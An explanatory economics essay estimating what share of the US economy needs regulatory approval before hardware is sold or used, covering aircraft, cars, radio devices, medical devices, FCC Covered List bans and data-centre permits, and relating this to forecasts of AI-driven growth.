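# How much of the economy needs approval before hardware is sold or used

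## Why the approved share of the economy matters

In most countries, some kinds of hardware legally need prior approval, which means that someone other than the maker must agree before the hardware is sold or used. An aircraft company can't deliver a new airliner until the aviation authority has certified the design. A utility needs a licence before it starts a reactor, and a developer usually needs a permit before laying a foundation. Most machines don't need this approval, so a firm that builds a new pump or lathe can usually ship it as soon as it works.

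The approved share matters for forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy. Some researchers expect AI systems to design and run factories, making industry grow many times faster. No standard statistic measures how much of those factories' output would have to wait for official approval, because statistical offices sort goods by type and buyer and don't record who had to approve them.

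### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that links approval to growth runs like this:

1. AI speeds up the design and production of physical goods.
2. Some of those goods need approval before anyone may sell, build or use them.
3. Approval does not speed up as much as design and production do.
4. Approval therefore limits growth in proportion to the share of the economy that needs it.

If AI speeds up production, approval will not necessarily lag behind. Much of an authority's work is reading documents and checking calculations, which AI may well take over early, and applicants with good AI can submit better files. But a public hearing lasts as long as the statute requires, a fatigue test on a wing takes months of repeated bending, and authorities do not have to adopt new tools just because applicants have.

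The last step is doubtful. A machine that needs no approval may stand idle because the building around it is still waiting for a permit, so a small approved share could hold up a great deal of output. The share can also overstate the effect of approval. An authority approves an aircraft design once, and the factory may then build hundreds of copies. Buyers can switch to products that need no approval. Approval also mostly delays output rather than preventing it. If a plant opens a year late, the loss is a year of its output plus the cost of the money tied up in it meanwhile, which a growth model such as Damon Binder's can estimate.

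### What the growth forecasts say about regulation

*The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three stages of a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In the first stage, AI tells human workers what to do next and reorganises firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this alone could raise physical output about tenfold. Very roughly, more productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their office work would double it again. In the second stage, robots replace all human physical labour, and growth depends on how fast robots and factories can make more of themselves. In the third stage, very small machines do the building, and their number might double in days or weeks.

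They mention regulation in their account of the first stage, in which AI directs human workers. This could spread quickly in principle, they write, but in practice the pace will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". They say only that human bottlenecks of some kind might slow the later stages. They do not say which rules they have in mind or how much output those rules would cover. They also call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

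Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the starting speed leaves out time spent waiting for permits, which is where approval would add delay. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note mistakenly prints "bn" for both, but the ratio is the same). If they made only factories and machines, they would double their capital in about two years. Adjusting for construction time, labour costs, factories that run day and night and better management by AI brings this to roughly a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar make only a small correction for construction time, because determined builders have finished very ambitious factories in under a year.

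A one-year wait for a permit matters more when the economy could grow faster. American output has grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). At that rate it doubles in about 22 years, so a one-year wait is a small fraction of the doubling time. In an economy that could otherwise double every year, the same wait is as long as the whole doubling time.

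Davidson and Hadshar do allow for a similar possibility in a caveat. If one type of physical capital improves more slowly than the rest as production expands, and nothing can replace it, that type could hold back all growth. Their caveat is about costs, but a type of building or power plant that needs a new permit for every site could have the same effect.

An older paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), discusses regulation at greater length. It weighs three arguments for explosive growth, defined as world output in some year exceeding its previous peak by 30% or more, and nine against it. Regulation is the first of the nine objections, but the paper mainly discusses rules about AI itself: limits on large training runs, bans on AI working unsupervised in courtrooms or hospitals, and copyright law that keeps data out of training. Erdil and Besiroglu judge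 it "unlikely" that such rules would block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards would tempt governments to allow AI, and enforcement would take more and more surveillance as training became cheaper. They also point to England, where smugglers got skilled workers and machinery out of the country despite bans on the emigration of such workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s.

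Only part of this applies to hardware. A government that would relax its AI rules for the sake of growth might relax its building permits too. But hardware rules are mostly easier to enforce. A reactor is large and stays in one place, and a licensing law and an agency to apply it already exist. Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI regulation to look more like nuclear arms control, which some violators evade, than like the regulation of nuclear energy. A reactor built by an AI-run factory would fall under nuclear energy regulation.

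So neither work measures how much of the economy needs approval, and neither set out to. Erdil and Besiroglu do, however, supply a small model that is useful for testing the last step of the argument. They built it to ask what happens if AI can cheaply do most tasks but not all of them. Output $Y$ depends on how much input each task receives, with the tasks numbered continuously from 0 to 1:

$$\left(\frac{Y}{A}\right)^{\rho} = \int_0^1 x_i^{\rho}\,di$$

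Here $x_i$ is the quantity of inputs (labour, machines) devoted to task $i$, and $A$ is productivity. $\rho$ is negative, and the lower it is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage in one task with plenty in another. If AI supplies practically unlimited input to every task except a fraction $f$, and the workers and machines this frees all move into the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of $f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$. With a tenth of tasks remaining and $\rho = -1$, output rises a hundredfold.

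Suppose instead that $f$ stands for the tasks that approval holds to their old pace. Moving the freed workers to these tasks may not help, since doubling the number of engineers on a project does not bring its permit any sooner. If the slow tasks keep only the inputs they had before, the same equation caps the rise in output at a factor of $f^{1/\rho}$, which is ten in the example. The table gives both ceilings for $\rho = -1$, as multiples of the original output.

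| Slow share of tasks | Freed inputs move into the slow tasks | Slow tasks keep only their old inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 |

With $\rho = -2$, the two figures for a 10% share drop to about 32 and about 3. The ceiling depends as heavily on how well other goods can replace the slow ones, and on whether resources can move, as it does on the share, so a slow tenth of the economy does not mean a tenth less growth. The model is crude. It gives a final level of output but not when the economy would reach it, and its assumption of unlimited input overstates what AI could do. Erdil and Besiroglu considered this argument weaker than their others, partly because they had no good information about $f$. They took their plausible values of $\rho$, between about −1.2 and −0.14, from research on how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, and approved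 and unapproved hardware may not replace each other equally well.

### The national accounts in one small example

The approved share of the economy depends on the total it is divided by. The national accounts include several possible totals, and the usual one is gross domestic product (GDP). FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, defines GDP as the value of the goods and services the economy produces, minus the value of those used up in production.

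Suppose an economy has three firms. A steel mill digs its own ore and sells $100 of steel in one year: $30 to a machine maker, $20 to a builder and $50 to households as nails and wire. The machine maker turns its steel into a rolling machine and sells it to the mill for $80, along with $10 of control software. The builder builds the mill a new hall for $60.

| Firm | Sales | Materials used up | Value added |
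|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mill | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Machine maker | $90 | $30 | $60 |
| Builder | $60 | $20 | $40 |
| Total | $250 | $50 | $200 |

The economy's gross output is its total sales, $250. That figure counts $50 of steel twice, once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the machine and the hall. A firm's value added is its sales minus the materials it uses up, and GDP is the sum of value added across all firms, $200. Final purchases also add up to $200, with households spending $50 and the mill spending $150 on its machine, software and hall.

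That $150 is fixed investment, or spending on things used for more than a year. The new hall is not counted among the mill's materials because making this year's steel does not use it up. Statisticians split business investment into structures (the hall, $60), equipment (the machine, $80) and intellectual property (the software, $10), which in real accounts also includes research and development.

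Suppose only the hall needs a permit. Its price is 40% of investment, 30% of GDP and 24% of gross output, and the builder's value added is 20% of GDP. All four percentages describe the same permit, so a claim that some share of "the economy" needs approval means little without a stated total.

The capital stock is the value of all existing buildings and machines, while investment is what firms add in one year. Buildings last longer than computers, so they make up a larger share of the stock than of a year's investment. Erdil and Besiroglu used a figure of $70 trillion for the American capital stock. Early in a boom, investment matters more than the stock, because new factories have to apply for permits that existing buildings already have.

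### American GDP and business investment

US GDP ran at $31.4 trillion a year in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Center for Business and Economic Research's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation and 4.3% after in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Applying the published growth rates to the earlier level gives roughly $33 trillion a year by the autumn of 2026.

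Business investment, which excludes housing and government projects, ran at an annual rate of $4.49 trillion in the first quarter of 2026 (FRED, *Private Nonresidential Fixed Investment*, 2026). That was 14.1% of GDP, up from 13.8% a year earlier (FRED, *Shares of gross domestic product*, 2026). All private fixed investment was 17.7% of GDP in 2025, according to FRED, so housing adds roughly another 4%.

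The 14.1% figure dates from April 2026 and is slightly out of date. In September, BEA revised its accounts back to 2021, as its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) had announced, and raised first-quarter growth from 2.1% to 2.5%. More importantly, investment has been growing faster than the rest of the economy. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, while the first estimate of GDP growth was 3.4%. If investment prices rose at the same rate as other prices, one such quarter would raise investment's share of GDP by about 0.3 of a percentage point. The figure for late 2026 is therefore probably somewhat above 14%.

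Structures are the smallest of the three parts of business investment. According to FRED, they made up 2.8% of GDP in the last quarter of 2025 and equipment made up 5.4%, which leaves about 5.7% for intellectual property. The recent surge has gone mostly into equipment and intellectual property. According to Rainey, spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and spending on software grew at 9.6%. Structures fell from 3.0% of GDP in early 2025 to 2.7% a year later, but the computers still need buildings to house them.

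Many of the computers also come from abroad. Econbrowser notes that AI investment contributed a lot to growth in the third quarter, but added less to GDP on net because so much of the money went on imported goods. Statisticians count an imported machine in full as investment and then subtract it as an import. An aircraft built in Europe and bought by an American airline needs American approval and counts as American investment, but it adds nothing to American GDP.

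## What counts as approval before sale or use

Whether a requirement counts as approval should depend on what the maker may not yet do and who can lift that restriction. Before selling a new machine, the maker may need a certificate, clearance, listing, declaration or mark. Some of these let an outsider stop the sale, while others only require the maker to run tests and keep the results. If they all counted as approval, almost everything with a plug would be included. Counting only decisions officially called "approval" would leave out most of the medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews, because the FDA "clears" them instead.

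### Four tests

A public authority, an accredited private body (a laboratory or certifier that the state has recognised as competent) or the maker itself may decide whether a product can be sold or used. Delegation can make it unclear which of them decides. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf. We treat whoever normally takes the final decision as the decision-maker, which for a new airliner design is still the FAA.

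The law may require approval before a firm sells a product, builds it or switches it on. Waiting for approval usually costs more at later stages because the firm has already spent more money. A developer waiting for a building permit has paid for land and drawings, while a utility waiting to start a finished reactor has already paid to build it.

An approval can cover a design, a single unit, a site or an operator, and one product may need several of these. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how the FAA approves an airliner's design. The maker proposes a design and agrees with the FAA on test flights with prototypes and on ground tests, which cover strength and extreme conditions. Once the FAA has verified the results, the maker may produce and sell that design. The FAA also issues an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft and a separate one to the airline that flies it. A building permit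 covers a site, so a developer who puts up the same warehouse in ten towns needs ten permits.

Finally, the decider must be able to refuse. Some laws only require a maker to notify an authority or register with it. These don't count as prior approval, because the maker can go ahead even if the authority objects. Refusals can be rare, since an office that grants 99 of every 100 applications still makes every applicant wait.

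*Certified Safe*, which proposes an FAA-style system for advanced AI models, defines "approval regulation" more narrowly. Under its definition, a firm may not market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that show it is safe. That fits aircraft and drugs, but it would exclude most buildings, which officials judge largely from drawings, and everything that private bodies certify. Building approval and private certification can both delay a new factory, so a measure of delay has to include them.

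### Four classes

Who decides, and whether they can refuse, is enough to sort hardware into four classes.

| Class | Who decides before sale or use | Can they refuse? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval | A public authority | Yes | Airliner designs, reactors, most buildings |
| Third-party certification | An accredited private body | Yes | Mobile phones in the United States |
| Self-declaration | The maker; authorities check afterwards, if at all | Nobody else has a say | Computer monitors without a radio transmitter |
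| No prior check | Nobody | No | Hammers |

Only official approval and third-party certification count as prior approval. Keeping the two separate makes sense because they would probably respond differently to a rush of applications. Private certifiers earn a fee for each job and can hire when business is good, whereas an authority usually has to wait for its budget before hiring.

Many products fall under several laws. A product like this belongs in the strictest class that applies to it under any of them, because one missing approval is enough to stop a sale.

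### Cars

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, sets the standards but "does not approve or certify vehicles". It has periodically tested vehicles for compliance since 1968. Makers don't have to design a car so that the official tests will work on it. In a notice on vehicles with novel designs, NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the test procedures govern only the agency's own testing.

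In the European Union the same car needs type approval. The maker applies to the authority of one member state. A designated technical service tests a sample, and the authority checks that the factory can build cars that match it. The approval is valid in every member state. This counts as official approval of a design under the four tests.

The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby group for American carmakers, describes the American system as "trust but verify" and type approval as the reverse. It adds that many carmakers find the American rules harder to meet, which may be true. But a carmaker in Europe has to wait for approval before it sells the first car, while a carmaker in the United States doesn't need prior approval for safety purposes.

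New cars in the United States need official approval only for their emissions. Under the Clean Air Act, nobody may sell one until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate of conformity, which it can refuse. Each certificate covers a group of similar vehicles for one model year. Because cars are a large item in the accounts, any estimate of the approved share ought to show them separately so that readers who care only about safety can exclude them.

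The EPA also certifies the diesel engines in excavators, tractors and generators. This approval covers only the engine, so the manufacturer can usually redesign the rest of the machine without further approval.

Self-declaration also works less well for unusual designs. If a new vehicle can't meet a safety standard, perhaps because the standard assumes a human driver, the maker needs an exemption, which NHTSA can refuse to grant. An industry that produced many unusual vehicles would need official safety approval more often than today's carmakers do.

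### Radio equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, has two procedures for devices that give off radio energy. The type of device determines which one applies, according to the FCC's *Approval Guide*. A maker must complete that procedure before importing or marketing the device.

Phones and other devices that transmit on purpose generally need certification, which the FCC describes as its most rigorous procedure. An accredited laboratory tests the device, and a private certifier recognised by the FCC reviews the results. Under *Equipment Authorization Procedures* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules, the certifier grants the application if the device can meet the technical standards and the grant would serve the public interest. The certificate names the FCC as the issuing authority, and the FCC makes the final decision in a dispute.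 Because the private certifier ordinarily decides whether to approve the device, this is third-party certification.

The maker or importer of a device that gives off radio energy only as a by-product, such as a monitor or a power supply, can use a supplier's declaration of conformity. The company measures the emissions itself, keeps the records and sends them to the FCC only if asked. Machine Design's *FCC Equipment Authorizations* notes that neither the FCC nor a certifier has to review the test reports. If the device also contains a transmitter, the maker can have the transmitter certified and use a declaration for the rest.

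The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) created the supplier's declaration by merging two older "self-approval" procedures. One required an accredited laboratory to run the tests, which made it more expensive, but it was not third-party certification because the maker still decided whether the device passed.

Much factory equipment needs neither procedure. The FCC exempts digital electronics used only as control or power systems in an industrial plant, so the maker of a computer-controlled lathe can usually skip both unless the lathe contains a radio transmitter.

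### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three levels of risk. For most low-risk devices, such as simple bandages, the company registers its factory, lists the product with the FDA and starts selling. The FDA makes no decision before the sale, so these devices have no prior check, although the company still has to follow manufacturing rules.

For most medium-risk devices, such as infusion pumps, the company must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already sold legally. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. For high-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves, the company needs full approval and must supply evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually including clinical trials. Clearance requires less evidence than full approval, but both count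 as official approval under the four tests. In both cases, the company may not sell the device until the FDA decides, and the FDA can refuse.

A low- or medium-risk device with no older equivalent can't rely on this comparison, so it needs a separate FDA decision and more evidence from the company. As with cars, a new kind of product faces a harder route than a new version of an old one.

The FDA lets accredited private reviewers examine some applications for clearance but makes the final decision itself, so those devices still fall under official approval. In the EU, private bodies decide on nearly all devices above the lowest level of risk. A heart valve therefore gets third-party certification in the EU and official approval in the US. With cars, however, only the European authorities approve safety.

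*Certified Safe* cites a figure of 20% for the share of American consumer spending that goes to FDA-regulated products. The share that needs approval before sale is smaller, because the 20% includes food, most of which companies can sell without asking the FDA first.

### Electrical goods and the CE mark

No general federal law requires a laboratory to test a toaster before it is sold. American rules on electrical goods mostly cover their use. Employers may generally use only electrical equipment that a recognised private laboratory, such as UL, has tested and "listed". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, decides which laboratories qualify. Local electrical codes also require listing for many items that an electrician wires into a building, and an inspector can refuse to pass the work without it. Large retailers often insist on a listing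 too, though the law does not require them to.

Most equipment for workplaces and fixed installations needs third-party certification before use, even though makers can legally sell it uncertified. For example, a toaster needs no prior check for use in a home kitchen, but in principle it needs certification for use in an office kitchen.

As an exception, OSHA allows self-declaration for equipment built for one particular customer. The manufacturer may determine that the equipment is safe, as long as the customer keeps the test data. This could matter a great deal for factories, because a company that filled its plants with purpose-built machines could use the exception far more than one that buys from a catalogue. A local inspector might still want a laboratory to examine the machines on site.

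Makers usually put the CE mark on European goods themselves, without asking anyone for approval. The maker assesses the product against EU law, writes a declaration of conformity and keeps a technical file for the authorities. EU safety law requires no outside check for ordinary household electrical goods. Makers of boilers and other pressure equipment can declare the lowest-hazard category themselves, but need an outside "notified body", a private organisation that a member state has designated, for the rest. Lifts always need one. The CE mark alone doesn't show which class a product belongs in, so one has to look up the rule for each product group.

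### A lighter check for light aircraft

These boundaries change, sometimes towards less control. Since 2004, makers of "light-sport" aircraft have been able to sell a design without a type certificate by declaring that it meets industry standards the FAA has accepted. The category used to allow at most two seats and, for land planes, 1,320 pounds. In July 2025 the FAA published a rule, known as MOSAIC, that has no fixed weight limit and allows aeroplanes with up to four seats, as long as they can fly slowly enough without stalling. The part of the rule about aircraft certification took effect in July 2026.

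Makers of many small aeroplanes can now use self-declaration instead of seeking a design approval that may take years. But the FAA, or an inspector acting for it, still issues an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft, and can refuse to do so. These aircraft therefore still need official approval, and the reform barely changes the share of the economy that does. It does shorten the wait, because inspecting one aircraft takes far less time than certifying a design.

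### Outside checks for machines that learn

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, adds checks. Under the old directive, makers declare for themselves that most machines meet its requirements. They can do this even for listed machines considered especially dangerous, such as certain presses and saws, if they follow European standards that cover all the relevant hazards.

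The new regulation removes this option for six product groups, which will need third-party certification. Four are mechanical, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered nail guns. The other two are safety components and machines that use machine learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. Manufacturers can still self-declare a robot arm that stops when someone breaks a light beam, but an outside body must examine an arm that relies on a learning camera system to judge whether a person is too close.

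How many machines this affects depends on how authorities interpret "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning on the factory floor. It is less clear whether it covers a robot whose maker trained the vision system and froze it before delivery.

For a series of identical machines, the new check is an approval of the design, so the maker can spread its cost over many copies. But anyone who later alters a machine substantially, including by changing its software, takes on the maker's duties and may have to repeat the assessment if the change creates or increases a risk. A factory where AI kept redesigning the machines could often be subject to this rule.

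### How a radio check became an import ban

The largest recent change in the United States came through the FCC's radio rules. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The first entries, in March 2021, covered equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. Listed equipment can't get a radio authorisation. Under the rules in the eCFR, this ban applies even to devices that would otherwise need only a supplier's declaration or no approval.

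In December 2025 the list began to cover whole categories of goods based on where they are made, regardless of who makes them, starting with foreign-made drones. Consumer routers followed in March 2026. On 28 July the FCC (2026) added "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current. According to the accompanying fact sheet (FCC, 2026), the robot entry means mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines, so the fixed robot arms in car factories appear not to be on the list.

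The check was originally for radio interference, and a maker whose device failed could fix it and apply again. A foreign maker of humanoid robots can't move its factory as easily, but it can ask the Department of War for a "conditional approval". Makers of inverters can also ask the Department of Homeland Security. According to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), applicants must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. A new foreign-made humanoid now needs official approval, while an identical robot from a qualifying American factory still needs only third-party certification or self-declaration, as both did before.

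Speed and reach help explain why the government used a telecoms regulator for this. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most devices with digital circuits or power supplies already need an FCC authorisation, and that the FCC doesn't reopen the security agencies' findings. The FCC usually updates the list the next business day. For robots and inverters, the findings arrived on 27 July and the ban began on 28 July. The government didn't need a new licensing agency because the authorisation requirement already existed.

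The ban applies only to new models, so shops can still import and sell models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep using what they have. Designs in this field date quickly, so the exemption will matter less each year. On 26 June 2026 the FCC also barred further imports and marketing of previously authorised models of equipment that entered the list in 2024 or earlier, closing what FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) calls a loophole.

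Officials have also changed the list's entries at short notice. Three weeks after the inverter ban, the FCC (2026) narrowed it to inverters that work alongside the public grid and can accept a remote connection, wired or wireless. It also exempted inverters that qualify for a tax credit for domestic production. Any other inverter counts as "foreign-produced" unless its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, or 75% for deliveries from 2029. An inverter assembled in an American factory from mostly imported parts could therefore still be on the list.

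Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has also refused authorisation to many devices that contain chips or other "logic-bearing" parts from companies named on the list, wherever the maker assembles the device. Within days it blocked two products because of parts from a Huawei subsidiary. In the same week it granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot. That waiver apparently went to Intel, since TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel won a waiver for its foreign-made factory robots.

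The FCC has proposed requiring certification for every device in the listed sectors, wherever it is made. If it adopts the proposal, American-made robots and inverters that now need only a supplier's declaration would need third-party certification. The FCC has also asked for comments on giving authorisations an expiry date. Goel and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the government is considering a list entry for optical transceivers, the parts that carry data between computers in a data centre.

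## Ways to measure the approved share

Suppose a manufacturer sells an excavator for $200,000, and the diesel engine accounts for $20,000 of that. The EPA has to certify the engine, but nobody has to approve the rest of the machine. One could say that 10% of the excavator needs approval, since the engine is 10% of its value, or 100%, since the excavator can't dig without its engine. If the engine maker already has its certificate, one could also say 0%, since the next excavator doesn't have to wait for a decision about anyone's design.

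Each figure is correct under its own definition. The direct share (10%) is the value of the approved items themselves, divided by the total. The gated share (100%) includes everything that nobody can use until an approved item is in place. The new-design share (0%) includes only output whose design has not yet been approved.

### The direct share

For a whole economy, the direct share is

$$D = \frac{\sum_i a_i v_i}{V}$$

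Here $v_i$ is the value of product group $i$, $a_i$ is the fraction of that value that needs prior approval, and $V$ is the total for the economy. For example, $a_i$ is 1 for airliners and 0 for hammers. Most of the work is estimating $a_i$ for the groups in between, because statisticians often put approved and unapproved products under one heading. One can calculate the sum for official approval alone, then again with third-party certification included.

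The values on top have to be of the same kind as the total underneath. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), the American industry's trade group, publishes two figures that show why. According to AIA's *2026 Facts & Figures* (2026), aerospace and defence companies and their suppliers had sales of $989 billion in 2025 but produced only $500 billion of value added, or 1.6% of GDP. Dividing their sales by GDP would give about 3.2%. Sales belong over gross output, which is nearly double GDP, as the Joint Economic Committee Republicans (2014) noted in a staff analysis for Congress. That division brings the result back to somewhere near 1.6%. (None of these is an approved share. About half of the industry's jobs are in defence and national security, which mostly fall outside civil aircraft certification.)

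Investment and the capital stock can also give very different shares. If spending on some type of capital grows at a steady rate $g$, and that capital loses a fraction $\delta$ of its value each year, the stock settles at

$$K = \frac{I}{\delta + g}$$

where $I$ is the current year's investment. Suppose firms spend $100 on buildings, which lose 3% of their value a year, and $200 on machines, which lose 15%. All the buildings need permits and none of the machines do. If spending grows by 3% a year, the existing buildings are worth about $1,667 and the machines about $1,111. The direct share is then 33% of investment but 60% of the capital stock.

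With growth of 60% a year, the same formula gives $159 of buildings and $267 of machines, so the direct share of the stock drops to 37%. Most capital is new when growth is that fast, so the choice between the two totals makes little difference.

Dollars are a poor unit for energy because fuel prices swing from year to year. The share of energy that comes from approved plants avoids this problem, provided it is calculated from energy delivered rather than plant capacity. Suppose a reactor and a solar farm have the same maximum output, but the reactor averages 90% of it over the year and the solar farm 25%. The reactor has half of their combined capacity but supplies 78% of their electricity.

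### Counting an aircraft engine twice

Aircraft engines need their own type certificates. eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* defines a "product" as an aircraft, an aircraft engine or a propeller, so a list of approved goods would have separate lines for engines and aircraft. The price of an aircraft usually includes its engines, so adding the two lines would count those engines twice.

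Suppose an engine maker buys $10 million of materials and sells a pair of engines for $30 million. An aircraft maker buys the engines and $25 million of other materials, then sells the finished aircraft to an airline for $80 million. GDP in this small economy is $1 billion.

| What one adds up | Amount | Divided by GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of both makers | $110 million | 11% |
| Price of the finished aircraft | $80 million | 8% |
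| Value added by both makers | $45 million | 4.5% |

The 11% figure is wrong because it counts the engines twice. The other two figures are legitimate. The 8% covers everything in the aircraft, including materials that needed no approval when the suppliers sold them, while the 4.5% covers only the work of the two firms that hold certificates.

The price of the finished product is usually easier to use, because investment statistics record an aircraft at the price the airline pays. An engine then needs its own entry only if it doesn't go into an American-built aircraft, such as when an airline buys it as a spare or the maker exports it to Airbus.

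Industry reports can lead to a similar mistake, because their totals include activity outside the industry. AIA puts the contribution of commercial aerospace to American GDP at $284.1 billion, but only $151.1 billion of this comes directly from the industry. *State of Canada's Aerospace Industry*, from the federal industry department, ISED, gives a total contribution of C$34.2 billion in 2024. The industry itself produced C$15.6 billion of this, its suppliers produced C$11.3 billion, and employees spending their wages accounted for the remaining C$7.3 billion. The everyday goods that employees buy don't need airworthiness certificates, so only the industry's own part, and perhaps some of the suppliers' part, belongs in an approved share.

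The Census Bureau and BEA both publish value added by industry, but BEA points out that the Census version includes services that firms buy from others, which BEA subtracts. Dividing a Census figure by BEA's GDP therefore gives a share that is somewhat too high.

### The gated share of a data centre

The gated share has the same form as the direct share:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i g_i v_i}{V}$$

The gated share instead uses $g_i$, the fraction of group $i$ that nobody can use until an approved item is in place. This fraction includes the approved items themselves, so the gated share is never smaller than the direct share.

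The two can differ greatly in a data centre. Damon Binder's growth model, which estimates how fast a fully automated economy could expand, splits the capital in an AI data centre into roughly 49% semiconductors, 10% electrical equipment, 7% construction, 7% machinery and 27% many other goods. The model puts the total at about $425,000 for each server with eight AI chips, so construction costs about $30,000 per server.

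If only the construction needs a permit, the direct share is 7%. But the servers can't run without a building that keeps them dry, powered and cool, so the permit also delays the use of the other $395,000, or about $13 of other capital for each dollar of construction. The gated share is therefore close to 100%, though it may be slightly lower because the owner can test some of the servers elsewhere or lend them out in the meantime.

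The definition makes more sense if it includes only new capital that depends on a particular item that needs approval and isn't yet in place. Nearly every machine depends on a power station, and power stations need approval, so a looser definition would cover nearly the whole economy. A power station that has been running for 20 years already has its approvals and doesn't delay new capital.

Gated shares for different approvals also overlap. The same data centre may need a building permit and an air-quality permit for its backup generators. Each permit gates nearly all of the servers, so adding the two shares would give almost 200%. A combined gated share must count each server once, however many approvals it needs. Abolishing one approval may not reduce the combined share, because the same servers may still need another. For example, if the county waives the building permit, the operator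 may still be unable to run the site without the air permit.

### Could the servers go into existing buildings?

A company refused a permit could put its servers in an existing building, so the gated share should be lower than nearly 100% to the extent that suitable space is available.

Let $u$ be the fraction of new servers that fit into existing space. Only the rest need new construction, so total spending falls slightly, from 1 to $1 - 0.07u$. The gated part is $1 - u$, which gives

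$$G = \frac{1-u}{1-0.07u}$$

| Servers that fit into existing space | Direct share | Gated share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 100% |
| 25% | 5.3% | 76% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 52% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 26% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Data centres currently have very little spare space. In the first half of 2026, the main markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity, of which 1.4%, or about 150 megawatts, was vacant, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*). The vacancy rate fell even though capacity under construction rose by 25% (Sharma (2026), in *Data center market faces all-time low vacancies despite record-breaking construction*). A separate figure puts North American vacancy at 1% (Patrizio (2026), in *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%*). Companies that own their data centres may have empty halls that these leasing figures miss, but probably not many, given the high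 demand.

Whether 1.4% vacancy is enough depends on how much capacity the industry wants to add. The vacant space can take about a seventh of the new servers if the industry wants 10% more capacity, and about a seventieth if it wants to double its capacity.

A better version of the objection is that operators regularly replace old servers with new ones in the same building, and those new servers don't need new construction either. The table below shows the gated share with and without replacement, assuming that operators replace a fifth of their capacity each year. The last column shows the share without replacement if data centres had as much empty space as American offices, where vacancy was 17.7% in July 2026 according to *US Office Vacancy Drops, Medical Office Defies Weakness* (Valerija I., 2026).

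| Capacity added in a year | 1.4% vacant | 1.4% vacant, a fifth replaced | 17.7% vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 30% | 0% |
| 50% | 97% | 71% | 66% |
| 100% | 99% | 83% | 83% |

The objection is strong when growth is slow, because an industry that mostly replaces old equipment can keep going for years with few new permits. The objection is much weaker in a boom, when the need for space soon exceeds what was empty at the start. If the space in use doubled every year, it would fill a 17.7% vacancy in three to four months and a 1.4% vacancy in about a week.

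Servers placed in the empty offices would usually need approval too. Few offices have the electrical supply or cooling that AI servers need, and installing these usually requires permits. A conversion may be approved faster than a new building, but its servers still have to wait, so they belong in the gated share.

### Airliners and the new-design share

The direct share for airliners is too high for some purposes. Nearly every jet Boeing delivers is an approved product, so the direct share of its deliveries is close to 100%, even though the FAA approved most of those designs years ago.

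Under federal rules, a production approval comes between the type certificate for a design and the airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. It lets a company make copies under a quality system that the FAA has checked. eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* entitles each new aircraft built under a production certificate to its own airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may inspect the aircraft first. A maker with only a type certificate must supply a statement that each aircraft matches the design, and the FAA must inspect every one.

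Each additional copy of an approved airliner therefore still needs official approval, but not a new design approval, which takes much longer. The certification programme for the 737 MAX 7, the smallest of Boeing's current 737s, began in 2018, and the FAA approved the design in August 2026 (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*). Boeing delivered 43 MAX jets of older designs in September 2026 and 32 in October (Catchpole (2026), in *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October*).

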